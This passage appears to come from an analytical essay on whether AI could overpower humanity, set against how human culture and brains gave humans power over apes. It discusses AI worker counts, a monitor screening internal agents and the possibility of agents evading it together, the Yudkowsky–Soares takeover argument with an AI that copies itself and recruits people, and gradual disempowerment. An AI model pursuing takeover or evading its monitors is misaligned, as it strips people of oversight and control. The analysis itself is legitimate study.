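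Epoch AI's median of 7 million workers is about a fortieth of Karnofsky's 300 million, but his figure was for 2036. OpenAI's spending on computing roughly doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025. If the number of workers also doubled every year, it would reach 300 million in early 2031. Epoch AI warns that spending growth might slow and that a more capable model might need more computing for each hour of work. In May 2026, Emberson and Sevilla found in Epoch AI's newsletter *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

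Estimates for 2026 are no more certain. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on a personal website, estimates that the world's compute can support about 6.8 million AI workers, roughly the number Epoch AI had found for one company. It assumes that each worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 tokens a second for 160 hours. Because there is so little agreement on how many tokens equal one worker, all these figures are best treated as accurate to no better than a factor of ten.

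They also count workers only for tasks that AI can already do. If one person can't do a job for eight hours, adding a million colleagues who lack the same skill doesn't help, and the same is true of AI. Seven million copies of GPT-5 were a large labour force for some tasks but useless for others, so they weren't the population that Karnofsky described.

A sharper challenge to his number comes from the forum post *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. Models such as OpenAI's o3 do better when they spend more computing on each problem. The first AI to match top experts might therefore be very expensive to run. As an illustration, the post supposes that a company has $15 million worth of computing an hour, that an expert costs $300 an hour, that the AI costs ten times as much for the same work, and that it works four hours for every hour a person does. The company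 could then run the equivalent of only 20,000 experts:

(15,000,000 / 300) × 4 / 10 = 20,000.

This is closer to the size of a large company than a civilization, and about 15,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's population, but it might grow quickly. The post estimates that the cost of a given level of ability had recently fallen about twentyfold a year. If the number of expert equivalents grew fiftyfold a year, it would reach a million in a year, and the post's writer suggests in the comments that scarcity might last three months or less. By the time expert equivalents became cheap, the same money could also buy small numbers of much more capable systems. Karnofsky's calculation is therefore a poor guide to the first few months of human-level AI, but the delay wouldn't give people long to prepare.

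Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that, by Anthropic's published count, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. These agents were already doing the kind of work that Ngo's recursive improvement requires. Their number is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million, although the count covers only one platform at one company.

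The figure isn't equivalent to 30,000 extra researchers, because an agent might spend hours waiting for a result and one employee might start dozens of them. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No area that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the company based this measure on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries a risk.

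The count also doesn't show that the agents pool what they learn, or that they could act together against the company. Every action passes through an automated monitor before it takes effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed in August, or a little over 20,000. Those agents were doing their ordinary work, so the rate is little evidence of what 30,000 agents could do if they tried to evade the monitor together.

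### Would copies invent as well as people do?

Henrich uses the term *collective brain* for a population whose size and connectedness determine how much it invents and retains. In the March 2025 interview, Patel argues that AIs could form a far better collective brain than people could. They could copy everything they know without teaching it, exchange internal states instead of words, and grow in number as long as there was hardware to run them. He asks whether we would recognize the resulting world.

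Henrich finds this interesting and sees great potential for expanding the collective brain, though he says he has no strong opinions about it. He is more interested in using AI to help groups of people, who have the advantage of caring about things and wanting to invent them. Patel later suggests that Henrich's work makes it less likely that a single superintelligence would be very powerful, and Henrich agrees, which puts both close to Grace's view of a single AI.

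Patel and Henrich also discuss whether a large population is enough. Patel doubts that any amount of natural selection would let ants land on the moon. Henrich replies that most human societies never reached the moon either, and that the ones that did had developed better standards of evidence. He concedes that culture alone couldn't have gotten chimpanzees there, because their genes would also have had to change. So the members of an AI population would need some minimum level of ability before its size could help much.

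Henrich's main reservation is that innovation depends on things a population of identical copies may lack, such as chance meetings. He cites a study that tracked people's phones in Silicon Valley and found that companies cited each other's patents more often when their employees went to the same coffee shops. Patel answers that AIs could in effect meet everybody at once. But meetings are useful when the participants know different things, and two fresh copies of one model don't.

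Henrich also says that a huge number of innovations began when somebody miscopied something and got a better result. Patel points out that language models already make plenty of mistakes, and Henrich accepts that there may be a way to use them. Adding random errors to a computer's work is easy, but it is harder to notice the rare error that improves something.

Outside shocks such as wars, pandemics and bad weather also bring new information into human societies. Henrich worries about an AI system that is too uniform and is exposed to too few of these shocks. AIs working in the real world would face many of the same shocks as people, so this concern applies mostly to AIs that learn from one another in isolation.

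Henrich thinks some of the most important innovations were institutions rather than technologies. He has argued that one branch of Christianity broke up large European kin groups into small monogamous families, with effects nobody planned. He isn't sure an AI would have thought of that.

The internet is a partial test of whether better connections produce more invention. Patel asks why it hasn't had a larger effect, and Henrich says he doesn't have a full answer. Even in this century, ideas flow more readily between two cities when a direct flight connects them, perhaps because people need to meet before they trust each other enough to share ideas. Copies of an AI with the same goals might not have this problem, but rival companies' AIs might, because their owners would have reasons to keep secrets.

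Patel responds to the worry about uniformity by arguing that AI developers could produce variety on purpose. A successful company such as SpaceX can't reliably copy its own culture and may lose it as people leave. If all its workers were AIs, someone could copy the entire company a thousand times and set the copies to work on different problems. They could also change how a copy made decisions, compare it with the original and keep the better version. Henrich warns that a perfect copy might stop working within a decade because the world had changed, but he agrees that running many variants could fix this.

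Patel's answer shows that developers could easily create variety, but not that it would be the right kind. They can vary only what they think to vary, or add changes at random, and a thousand versions of one model may still share blind spots. Researchers have begun to measure how similar different models are.

Choosing among the variants may also be slow, as in Henrich's example of bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Rinsing makes it taste better but leaves enough cyanide to poison people gradually. South American populations developed a long process that makes it safe, probably because families that prepared it more carefully were healthier and others copied them. Someone who tested a thousand recipes by taste would have quickly chosen a dangerous one. Henrich thinks cultural evolution can select for small benefits, but that this might take a thousand years. AIs could shorten the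 wait by understanding chemistry, or by simulating the result when they have a good model. But they might have to try a new way of organizing a company or a government to find out whether it works.

An AI collective could also get variety from people. It wouldn't need to produce every new idea itself as long as it could read what humans publish and watch what human institutions try. Henrich's reservations therefore apply more to a society of AIs that has cut itself off from people or replaced them than to AIs that are still working inside human civilization when the contest begins.

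## The case that the difference does not matter

Some people think human civilization makes AI dominance harder and others think it makes it easier, but both groups agree that the source of human power matters. Two other arguments imply that it hardly affects the outcome. One is that a sufficiently capable AI would defeat humanity regardless of what made humans more powerful than other apes, because a wide enough gap in ability outweighs numbers and accumulated culture. The other is that people could lose control of their civilization without any contest, by gradually handing its work over to machines. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both end with people no longer in charge, but they have different premises, and most objections to one do not apply to the other.

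### A wide enough gap

Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 reply to Chollet, written for MIRI, that ability is important. Chollet had complained that people who expect an intelligence explosion think of intelligence as a property of individual agents. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't see what the word "individual" added. If a hundred programs consistently pursue one goal, anyone who gets in their way faces the same problem whether we call the programs a hundred agents or one.

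This weakens any objection that depends on the AI being a single mind, but only if the programs act as one, as Karnofsky assumed his 300 million copies would. Humanity would also count as one very large agent if it acted together, so we learn little from counting the minds on each side until we know how well each side cooperates.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence alone gave people great power, those with the highest IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky's objection that all people have the same kind of brain applies here too, and he gives a genetic reason for it. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, and half the population carried each one. The chance that someone had all ten would be

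(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

A complicated ability depends on many genes working together. If each of those genes were rare, the full set would appear too rarely for natural selection to favour its parts. Complicated abilities therefore tend to be either common to a whole species or absent from it.

Yudkowsky thinks von Neumann's career is weak evidence about what a mind could do with a brain a hundred times larger that thought a million times faster, just as the failures of the cleverest chimpanzees are weak evidence about whether humans could reach the moon. Von Neumann would probably have achieved about as much whether or not such a mind could take over.

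That is a good answer to Chollet, but it only removes a reason to doubt that such a mind would be powerful. Yudkowsky acknowledges that MIRI's reply is a test of Chollet's arguments, not a full case for an intelligence explosion.

### AlphaGo Zero

The positive evidence comes from games. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, although civilization had put a lot of effort into chess. Yudkowsky treats this as a counterexample to the general rule that would be needed to support Chollet's claim that no AI could build a greater AI by itself. That rule is that no single agent can get much further alone on a problem civilization has already worked hard on. Anyone who still thinks that no single agent can surpass civilization at designing AI has to explain why games are an exception.

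His main example is Go, a board game that people have played for more than two thousand years. Professionals usually start as children, learning from strong players and from records of old games. DeepMind trained its first AlphaGo program partly on human games, and in 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that it started with only the rules, trained for three days, and then beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0, and that it also came up with new moves.

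AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. For each position, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search procedure used these estimates to explore possible continuations and choose better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The program then trained the network to predict the search's moves and the winner of the game. The improved network made the search stronger, which in turn produced better moves for training. The first games were close to random, but the program soon played better than any human.

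AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go and surpassed what people know about the game. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" couldn't do the same with reasoning and science. He argues that humanity also taught itself, since no aliens were there to teach us.

AlphaGo Zero is also a different kind of evidence from the copying and inheritance that Ngo and Karnofsky describe, because it played better without learning from human games. In a commentary quoted by Axios, the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that AIs based on this kind of learning can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise. But human games are only a small part of human culture, and AlphaGo Zero's designers still gave it a search method, a type of neural network and specialized chips that came from the rest of civilization.

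One plausible reason games are an exception is that they are easy to simulate and score. The rules of Go are fixed and complete, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Every game ends with a clear winner, and playing another takes only a little computing time. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in its three days of training. A person playing five games a day would need almost 2,700 years to play that many.

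Science and politics differ from Go because nobody has a complete list of their rules. Results can also be slow. An experiment may take years, and a new law may take decades to show its effects, and even then people may disagree about whether it worked. An opponent in a conflict can also do things that no simulation included. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point when they compared self-driving cars with AlphaZero. Mathematics and much of programming are closer to Go, because a computer can check many of the answers.

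### How much experience is enough

Yudkowsky accepts that any general learner needs some experience before it can master a particular problem, but he says it doesn't follow that it needs a lot. He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula in probability, says that after *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance that the next flip will be heads is

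(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Laplace's rule starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2, and after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. Suppose the coin lands heads 73% of the time. A program with the number 73% built in will do better at first, but Laplace's rule will probably be near 3/4 within a dozen flips and close to 73% after a couple of hundred. If the coin instead lands heads 7% of the time, the rule's estimate will approach 7%, while the program will keep predicting 73%.

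Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky answers in the MIRI reply that the real world contains patterns, and some learners can find more kinds of pattern than others. Laplace's rule can find any bias in a coin, but a person can also notice that the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Solomonoff induction, at the far end of this scale, is an idealized method that could learn any pattern a short computer program can produce, although no real computer could run it. Yudkowsky places both humans and AlphaGo Zero on the same scale, with no sharp break between them.

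But the coin also shows why feedback matters. When a coin lands heads with probability *p*, the typical error in an estimate based on *n* flips is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For the 73% coin, the estimate is typically off by about 13 percentage points after 12 flips and about 3 points after 200. Greater intelligence can't get much more out of the flips themselves. If each flip took a year, a superintelligence that had only the flips to learn from would need about 200 years to get within 3 points, just as we would. It could do better only by finding other evidence, perhaps by weighing the coin or working out the physics of the toss.

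The question for science and politics is therefore how much a better mind could learn from evidence that already exists or is easy to collect. The answer probably differs between fields. In 2017 Yudkowsky asked sarcastically whether an AI couldn't solve the protein-folding problem, working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It had learned from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had determined over about fifty years. AlphaFold found something in these structures that no person had found, but it needed them to do so. Government has no comparable collection of cases with known right answers.

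### From greater ability to victory

To defeat humanity, an AI would also have to turn its ability into physical power. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI that could design proteins to order might create its own biology and then machines that build copies of themselves. It would then need very little from the human economy, unlike the household to which Grace compared an AI. This step has much less evidence behind it than the claim that machines can outthink people at particular tasks. Laboratories owned by people would have to make the first proteins, and the AI might need many rounds of testing to find designs that worked.

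In 2022, Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, replied briefly to Grace's essay. He wrote that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in every living cell, show that there are great powers we lack only because we don't understand enough. Ribosomes do show that such machines are physically possible, but evolution produced them by trial and error over a very long time, so they don't show that an AI could design something similar mostly by thinking.

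Grace argued that if the usual case for AI risk were sound, it would also show that corporations threaten human existence, because they too pursue goals and can do more than any one person. Soares replied that humans "can't stack into superintelligent corps", and that if they could, we would indeed have to make sure such corporations had the right values.

If Soares is right, adding people to an organization eventually stops helping with the hardest problems, and no number of people could replace a much better mind. But he said this in a single clause and gave no evidence for it. Companies make things that nobody could make alone, such as pencils, but mostly because making a pencil takes many kinds of knowledge, none of them especially difficult. Yudkowsky offers some evidence in Kasparov's 1999 win over thousands of people who chose their moves together online, but we can't tell from one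 chess game where the limit is for groups in general.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the best-known version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They distinguish hard predictions from easy ones. Someone playing a top chess program can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would be similar, so they don't think their case depends on knowing how the AI would win.

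The chess prediction is easy because people have watched these programs win thousands of times. Nobody has watched an AI fight a civilization, so confidence about the result has to come from an argument about how large the gap would be and how much it would matter. In the book's illustrative scenario, an AI called Sable runs many copies of itself and gets people to work for it, so the scenario relies on copying and human civilization's resources as well as greater intelligence.

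In a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objects that the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on an intelligence explosion that they do little to defend. They think people will get only one chance, because AIs weak enough to study safely will teach us too little about an AI strong enough to kill everyone. But if AI improves gradually, people will have time to learn from dangerous systems that they can still defeat. A new AI would also face a civilization that already had the previous generation of AIs, so it would have to be far ahead of both those AIs and unaided people. The review gives a reason to doubt that a wide gap will open, though it doesn't show that such a gap would be harmless.

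### Losing control without a contest

AI could also take over most of the decisions about humanity's future without defeating anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three kinds of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems dominate people by actively exercising power over them, and incapacitate people by undermining their ability to get what they want. People are disenfranchised when AI systems, rather than humans, play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Disenfranchised people could remain comfortable and unharmed, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect something worse than domination.

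*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this might happen. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people in order to run. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give people some of what they want. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI systems do the work, it goes away, and people's deliberate influence also gets weaker.

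Growers, shippers and baristas provide coffee to strangers who can pay for it, and most people can pay because they earn money by working. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. In Restrepo's (2025) analysis, if computers could do all economically valuable work, wages would approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of income would approach zero.

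A simplified version shows why. Suppose there are *L* workers, each doing work that would otherwise take *h* units of computing power, while *Q* units of computing power do all the other work. Labour's share of income is then

*hL* / (*hL* + *Q*).

If computers do as much work as people, labour receives half, and if they do 99 times as much, it receives 1%. Wages don't have to fall in this example, because people's share shrinks when the rest of the economy outgrows them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford what they need.

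Governments would change for similar reasons. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies with today's rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. A government that doesn't need skilled workers has less reason to pay for schools. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces wouldn't need their agreement. Oil states show that governments can become less responsive when they don't need their citizens' taxes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so losing one form of dependence doesn't always destroy institutions that already work.

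The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it usually disappeared with them. If AI systems also create, choose and pass on ideas, an ideology could survive however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, these became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. People did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, so the example is only weak evidence that a culture could continue without them.

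People might try to use one system to repair another, for example by having the government tax AI and give everyone an income. Kulveit and his co-authors warn that this could shift the problem elsewhere. Citizens would come to depend on the government, which today depends on them for money. Companies could also spend some of their AI profits on lobbying. A firm or country that kept people in charge of every decision might fall behind those that didn't.

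### How capable the AI would have to be

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an AI that wants power, a sudden jump in what AI can do, or an AI that can outthink humanity. An AI that did most jobs about as well as an ordinary employee, at a lower price, could replace people without being better than the best human at anything. On Ngo's scale, *n* can be one, whereas Yudkowsky's argument requires a system somewhere near the level of a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, at least in whatever areas decide the conflict.

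This condition is still hard to meet. Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines will compete with people "in almost all societal functions", including decision-making, art and companionship. An AI that was brilliant at software but poor at management and physical work wouldn't be enough. Their argument therefore requires cheap, broadly competent AI, while Yudkowsky's could in principle hold with a single system far ahead of us in a few important fields.

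Gradual disempowerment also changes the role of civilization in the ape comparison. Grace expects an AI to face a society whose members can refuse to deal with it. Kulveit and his co-authors describe a society whose own companies and governments bring AI in because it is useful to them. Accumulated institutions don't protect people if they no longer depend on people.

### Who would still have power?

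The strongest objections concern ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that people might stop earning wages but points out that some would still own the machines. If AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, competition from new copies might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Human owners could also have capable AIs invest for them, so they wouldn't need to understand the new economy to keep their share of it.

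Defenders of the paper answer that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that legal ownership may not bring control. The British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. People who own the wealth of one era can also lose their position in the next. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting out far richer. These examples show that formal power can become empty, but in both cases the power went to other people. English kings also lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution, so their case is a poor model for a change that nobody resists.

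This leads to what I think most readers will find the most convincing part of the notes.

The notes raise the question of how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose control. There are only a few dozen such people, they want to keep their power, and honest AI advisers would warn them about anything that threatened it. It is more likely that a small group keeps its power while everyone else loses theirs. The notes include a personal judgment that all humans losing power despite reliable AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want. In contrast, Kulveit and colleagues quote AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate, also a personal judgment, of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction.

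The objection is strong against the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered. It is less comforting for anyone outside the small group, who would lose the same bargaining power either way. One possible reply is that an AI working for a government or company might serve the institution rather than the person who nominally runs it. Anyone making this reply would need to explain why that person, who would have strong reason to notice and change the AI's instructions, would fail to do so.

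*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. People might get more of what they care about by delegating to an AI that shares their goals and is more competent than they are. Because the process is gradual, they could study the problems as they appeared and use AI to help solve them. But some early signs, such as wages, could mislead them. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

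*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. It defines permanent disempowerment as requiring people to lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so showing that people depend on AI is not enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and his co-authors also expect elections to continue, but they doubt that votes will have as much effect once officials rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws.

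The early stages may not look like a loss of human control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before competing with autonomous AI agents. A worker who lost a job to such a team would have lost it partly to another person, who might well defend the arrangement.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios leave out conflict, because in them feedback only ever makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies respond to what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its accounts were sound. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could produce mass movements, bans or violence long before the AI arrived.

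Kulveit and his co-authors say slightly more about resistance in their paper than Jedlička suggests. They discuss regulation, taxes and cultural opposition, and explain why they expect competition to weaken these. But they don't show that it always would. If people do resist, there will be a contest after all, between those who want to keep humans in charge and the institutions that profit from replacing humans. The outcome would depend partly on how well people organized and on how early they started, because a strike works only while employers still need the strikers.

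## Whether brains or accumulated culture gave humans their power

Grace and Chollet attribute human power to the knowledge that people inherit and share. The simplest form of the ape comparison attributes it to the human brain. Separating the two effects would require changing the brain while keeping the culture fixed, or changing the culture while keeping the brain fixed. Nobody can do that to our ancestors, but some human groups, and some apes in human care, have come fairly close to one of these conditions.

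### Explorers, cassava and bows

European explorers stranded in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years often starved to death. They had the same kind of brain as the foragers and often better equipment, but they didn't know what to eat or how to prepare it. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but they probably skipped the preparation that stops it from destroying vitamin B1. Both men died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

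A few months of hunger are too short to show what a clever person could eventually work out. The history of bitter cassava in Africa is better evidence, because farmers had generations to learn how to prepare it. The plant arrived without the South American process for making it safe. Henrich told Patel that Africans began eating improperly prepared cassava and suffered from goitre and cyanide poisoning. Many African communities later found good methods, but outbreaks of poisoning still occur some four centuries after the plant arrived.

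People can also use a technology well without understanding it. Henrich described a study in which researchers asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania about their bows. The hunters had learned some of the mechanics from using them, but they couldn't say what a different wood would do because they had never tried one. People in such societies typically answer that it is their custom when asked why they do things a certain way. Following custom is often sensible, since nearly any change to a good design makes it worse.

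Culture can also make one group much more powerful than another with similar brains. The Inuit spread from northern Alaska to Greenland with bows, dog sleds, whaling boats and social practices that kept distant communities in touch. According to Henrich, they eventually exterminated the Dorset people, who had no bows. He thinks the Dorset probably once had better technology, but lost some of it as they spread out and their languages diverged.

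About 70,000 years ago, a group of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people in the Near East began to expand across Eurasia. They interbred with the Neanderthals but also replaced them, even though Neanderthals had larger brains. Henrich says geneticists have found no obviously big changes in the newcomers' DNA that would explain this. He suspects the newcomers had the better collective brain, because DNA suggests that they had a larger population and that Neanderthals lived in very small groups. He adds that nobody knows exactly what gave the newcomers the advantage.

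Brain size is a crude measure of ability, though. Neanderthals had heavier bodies and differently shaped brains, and geneticists could easily miss a small genetic change that mattered a lot. The way Neanderthals thought might even have kept their groups small.

### Toddlers and apes

If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, even young children should do better at every kind of mental task. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, an age when writing, arithmetic and school have had little influence.

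Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests. The physical tasks covered space, quantity and cause, such as following a hidden reward when it moved or using a stick to reach it. The social tasks covered communication, learning from others and understanding what others intend. In one social task, the participant watched someone solve a problem whose solution was simple but not obvious, and then had to solve it too.

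| Group | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

Chimpanzees beat the children at adding quantities and using the stick, while the children were better at judging causes before they acted. On average the two groups tied. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have an early talent for learning from other people, and that children use it to absorb the culture that later puts adults so far ahead. They expect a child growing up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

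That conclusion gives culture a large role, but the early talent is itself a feature of the human brain. The tie is also limited evidence, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the toddlers were two and a half and their brains had years left to grow. If humans' advantage in physical reasoning develops later, the test would miss it.

The gap on the social tasks may also be partly due to upbringing. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list nine studies that compared apes with children, including Herrmann and her co-authors' study. In all nine, the researchers tested the apes, but not the children, in cages. Most of the children had families who pointed things out to them every day, while most of the apes lived in institutions.

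When Leavens and colleagues re-examined another of the nine studies, they looked separately at Chantek, an orangutan, and Erika, a chimpanzee, who had both grown up in a human cultural environment. These two used a pointing finger to find hidden objects about as well as children aged two and a half to three. Distance also mattered. In one study, none of ten apes gestured towards food before walking up to it, but the food was six metres away, while the children's toys had been less than two metres away. When Leavens's team put food at about the children's distance, roughly half of 166 chimpanzees gestured from where they were.

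Herrmann and her co-authors chose apes who had grown up in close contact with human carers, which answers part of this criticism. But growing up in a sanctuary is different from growing up in a family, so some of the gap between 74% and 35% probably comes from experience. The experiment can't show how much.

### How a population can lose a skill

The number of people in a society may matter as well as what each of them can learn. Henrich (2004) modeled this mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Suppose *N* people try to copy the best net maker they know. Most of them make worse nets, and a typical copier falls short by α. But people misunderstand the expert in different ways, and β measures how much their results vary. Occasionally someone makes a better net than the expert's by luck or mistake, and the next generation copies that person.

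Henrich draws each copier's result from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, and the best of *N* people is expected to be β ln *N* better than the average. So learners gain β ln *N* by choosing the best person to copy, and then lose α − 0.577β by copying imperfectly. In each generation, average skill changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

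The skill improves when this is positive and decays when it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the smallest population that can keep the skill:

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The answer is about 227 learners for a skill with α/β = 6 and about 1,674 for a harder skill with α/β = 8. The table gives the change per generation for both skills, in units of β.

| Number of learners | Easier skill (α/β = 6) | Harder skill (α/β = 8) |
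|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4,000 | +2.9 | +0.9 |

A society that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000 would keep improving at the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one. Individuals might reinvent the harder skill many times, but there would be too few people to copy it, and it would decay again.

Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so his model can't show that brains are unimportant. Brains matter a lot in the model. Both α and β depend partly on how well a learner can infer what the expert is doing, and lowering α/β from 8 to 6 helps a society keep a skill as much as having 7.4 times as many people would. If chimpanzees learning the easier skill had a ratio of 12 instead of 6, they would need about 91,000 learners in contact with one another to keep it, and a chimpanzee community rarely has more than 200 members.

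### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut them off. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had no fishhooks, nets, barbed spears or bone tools.

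The Tasmanians' ancestors did have bone tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago. Rhys Jones estimated that 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich excludes children from that figure and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which leaves about 1,000 learners for each skill, or 800 without the oldest adults. That would be enough people to sustain the easier skill in the example, but too few to sustain the harder one.

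Climate is not a convincing alternative explanation. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego lived in an even colder maritime climate and hunted much the same kinds of animals, but they had bows, nets, harpoons and sewn canoes. They were also at least twice as numerous and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and Henrich's model. They say that bone points are the only kind of artifact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder to make. If that is right, they didn't lose their hardest skills first, contrary to what the model predicts.

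Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude. It is also uncertain whether people once fished, because the old fish bones might have come from the stomachs of seals they butchered. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if coastal foragers had never learned to fish. But his model is about the loss of skills, so it would not cover a skill they never had.

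Vaesen and his co-authors also object that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where everyone copied either a parent or whatever was most common, larger populations were no more skilled. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already covered this. If people copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time, the formula is multiplied by *p*, so skills change more slowly but the population needed to keep them stays the same. They add that children in these societies learn from their parents first and later switch to anyone who is clearly better. For example, Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters.

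The reply mostly works, but the 2004 formula assumes that children who learn from their parents lose no skill on average. If they lose as much copying a parent as they would copying an expert, a society could need up to 1/*p* times as many learners. With *p* = 0.1, the number needed for the easier skill rises from 227 to as many as 2,270. Population size would still matter, but Tasmania's 800 to 1,000 learners might no longer be enough even for that skill.

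Comparisons between living or recent societies haven't settled the question. Vaesen and his co-authors, including Mark Collard, found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as the risk of running out of food. Six found no effect of population size. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, an earlier paper by Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), reports that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups.

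Henrich and colleagues say the negative studies counted only a group's members, not everyone who shares ideas with them. A band of 500 that trades and marries with its neighbours may share ideas with many thousands. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* supports the general point that a headcount can mislead. In its models, a population can behave as if it were much smaller than it is when many people learn from a single person. But supporters of the theory can attribute any negative result to these connections between people unless researchers measure them independently.

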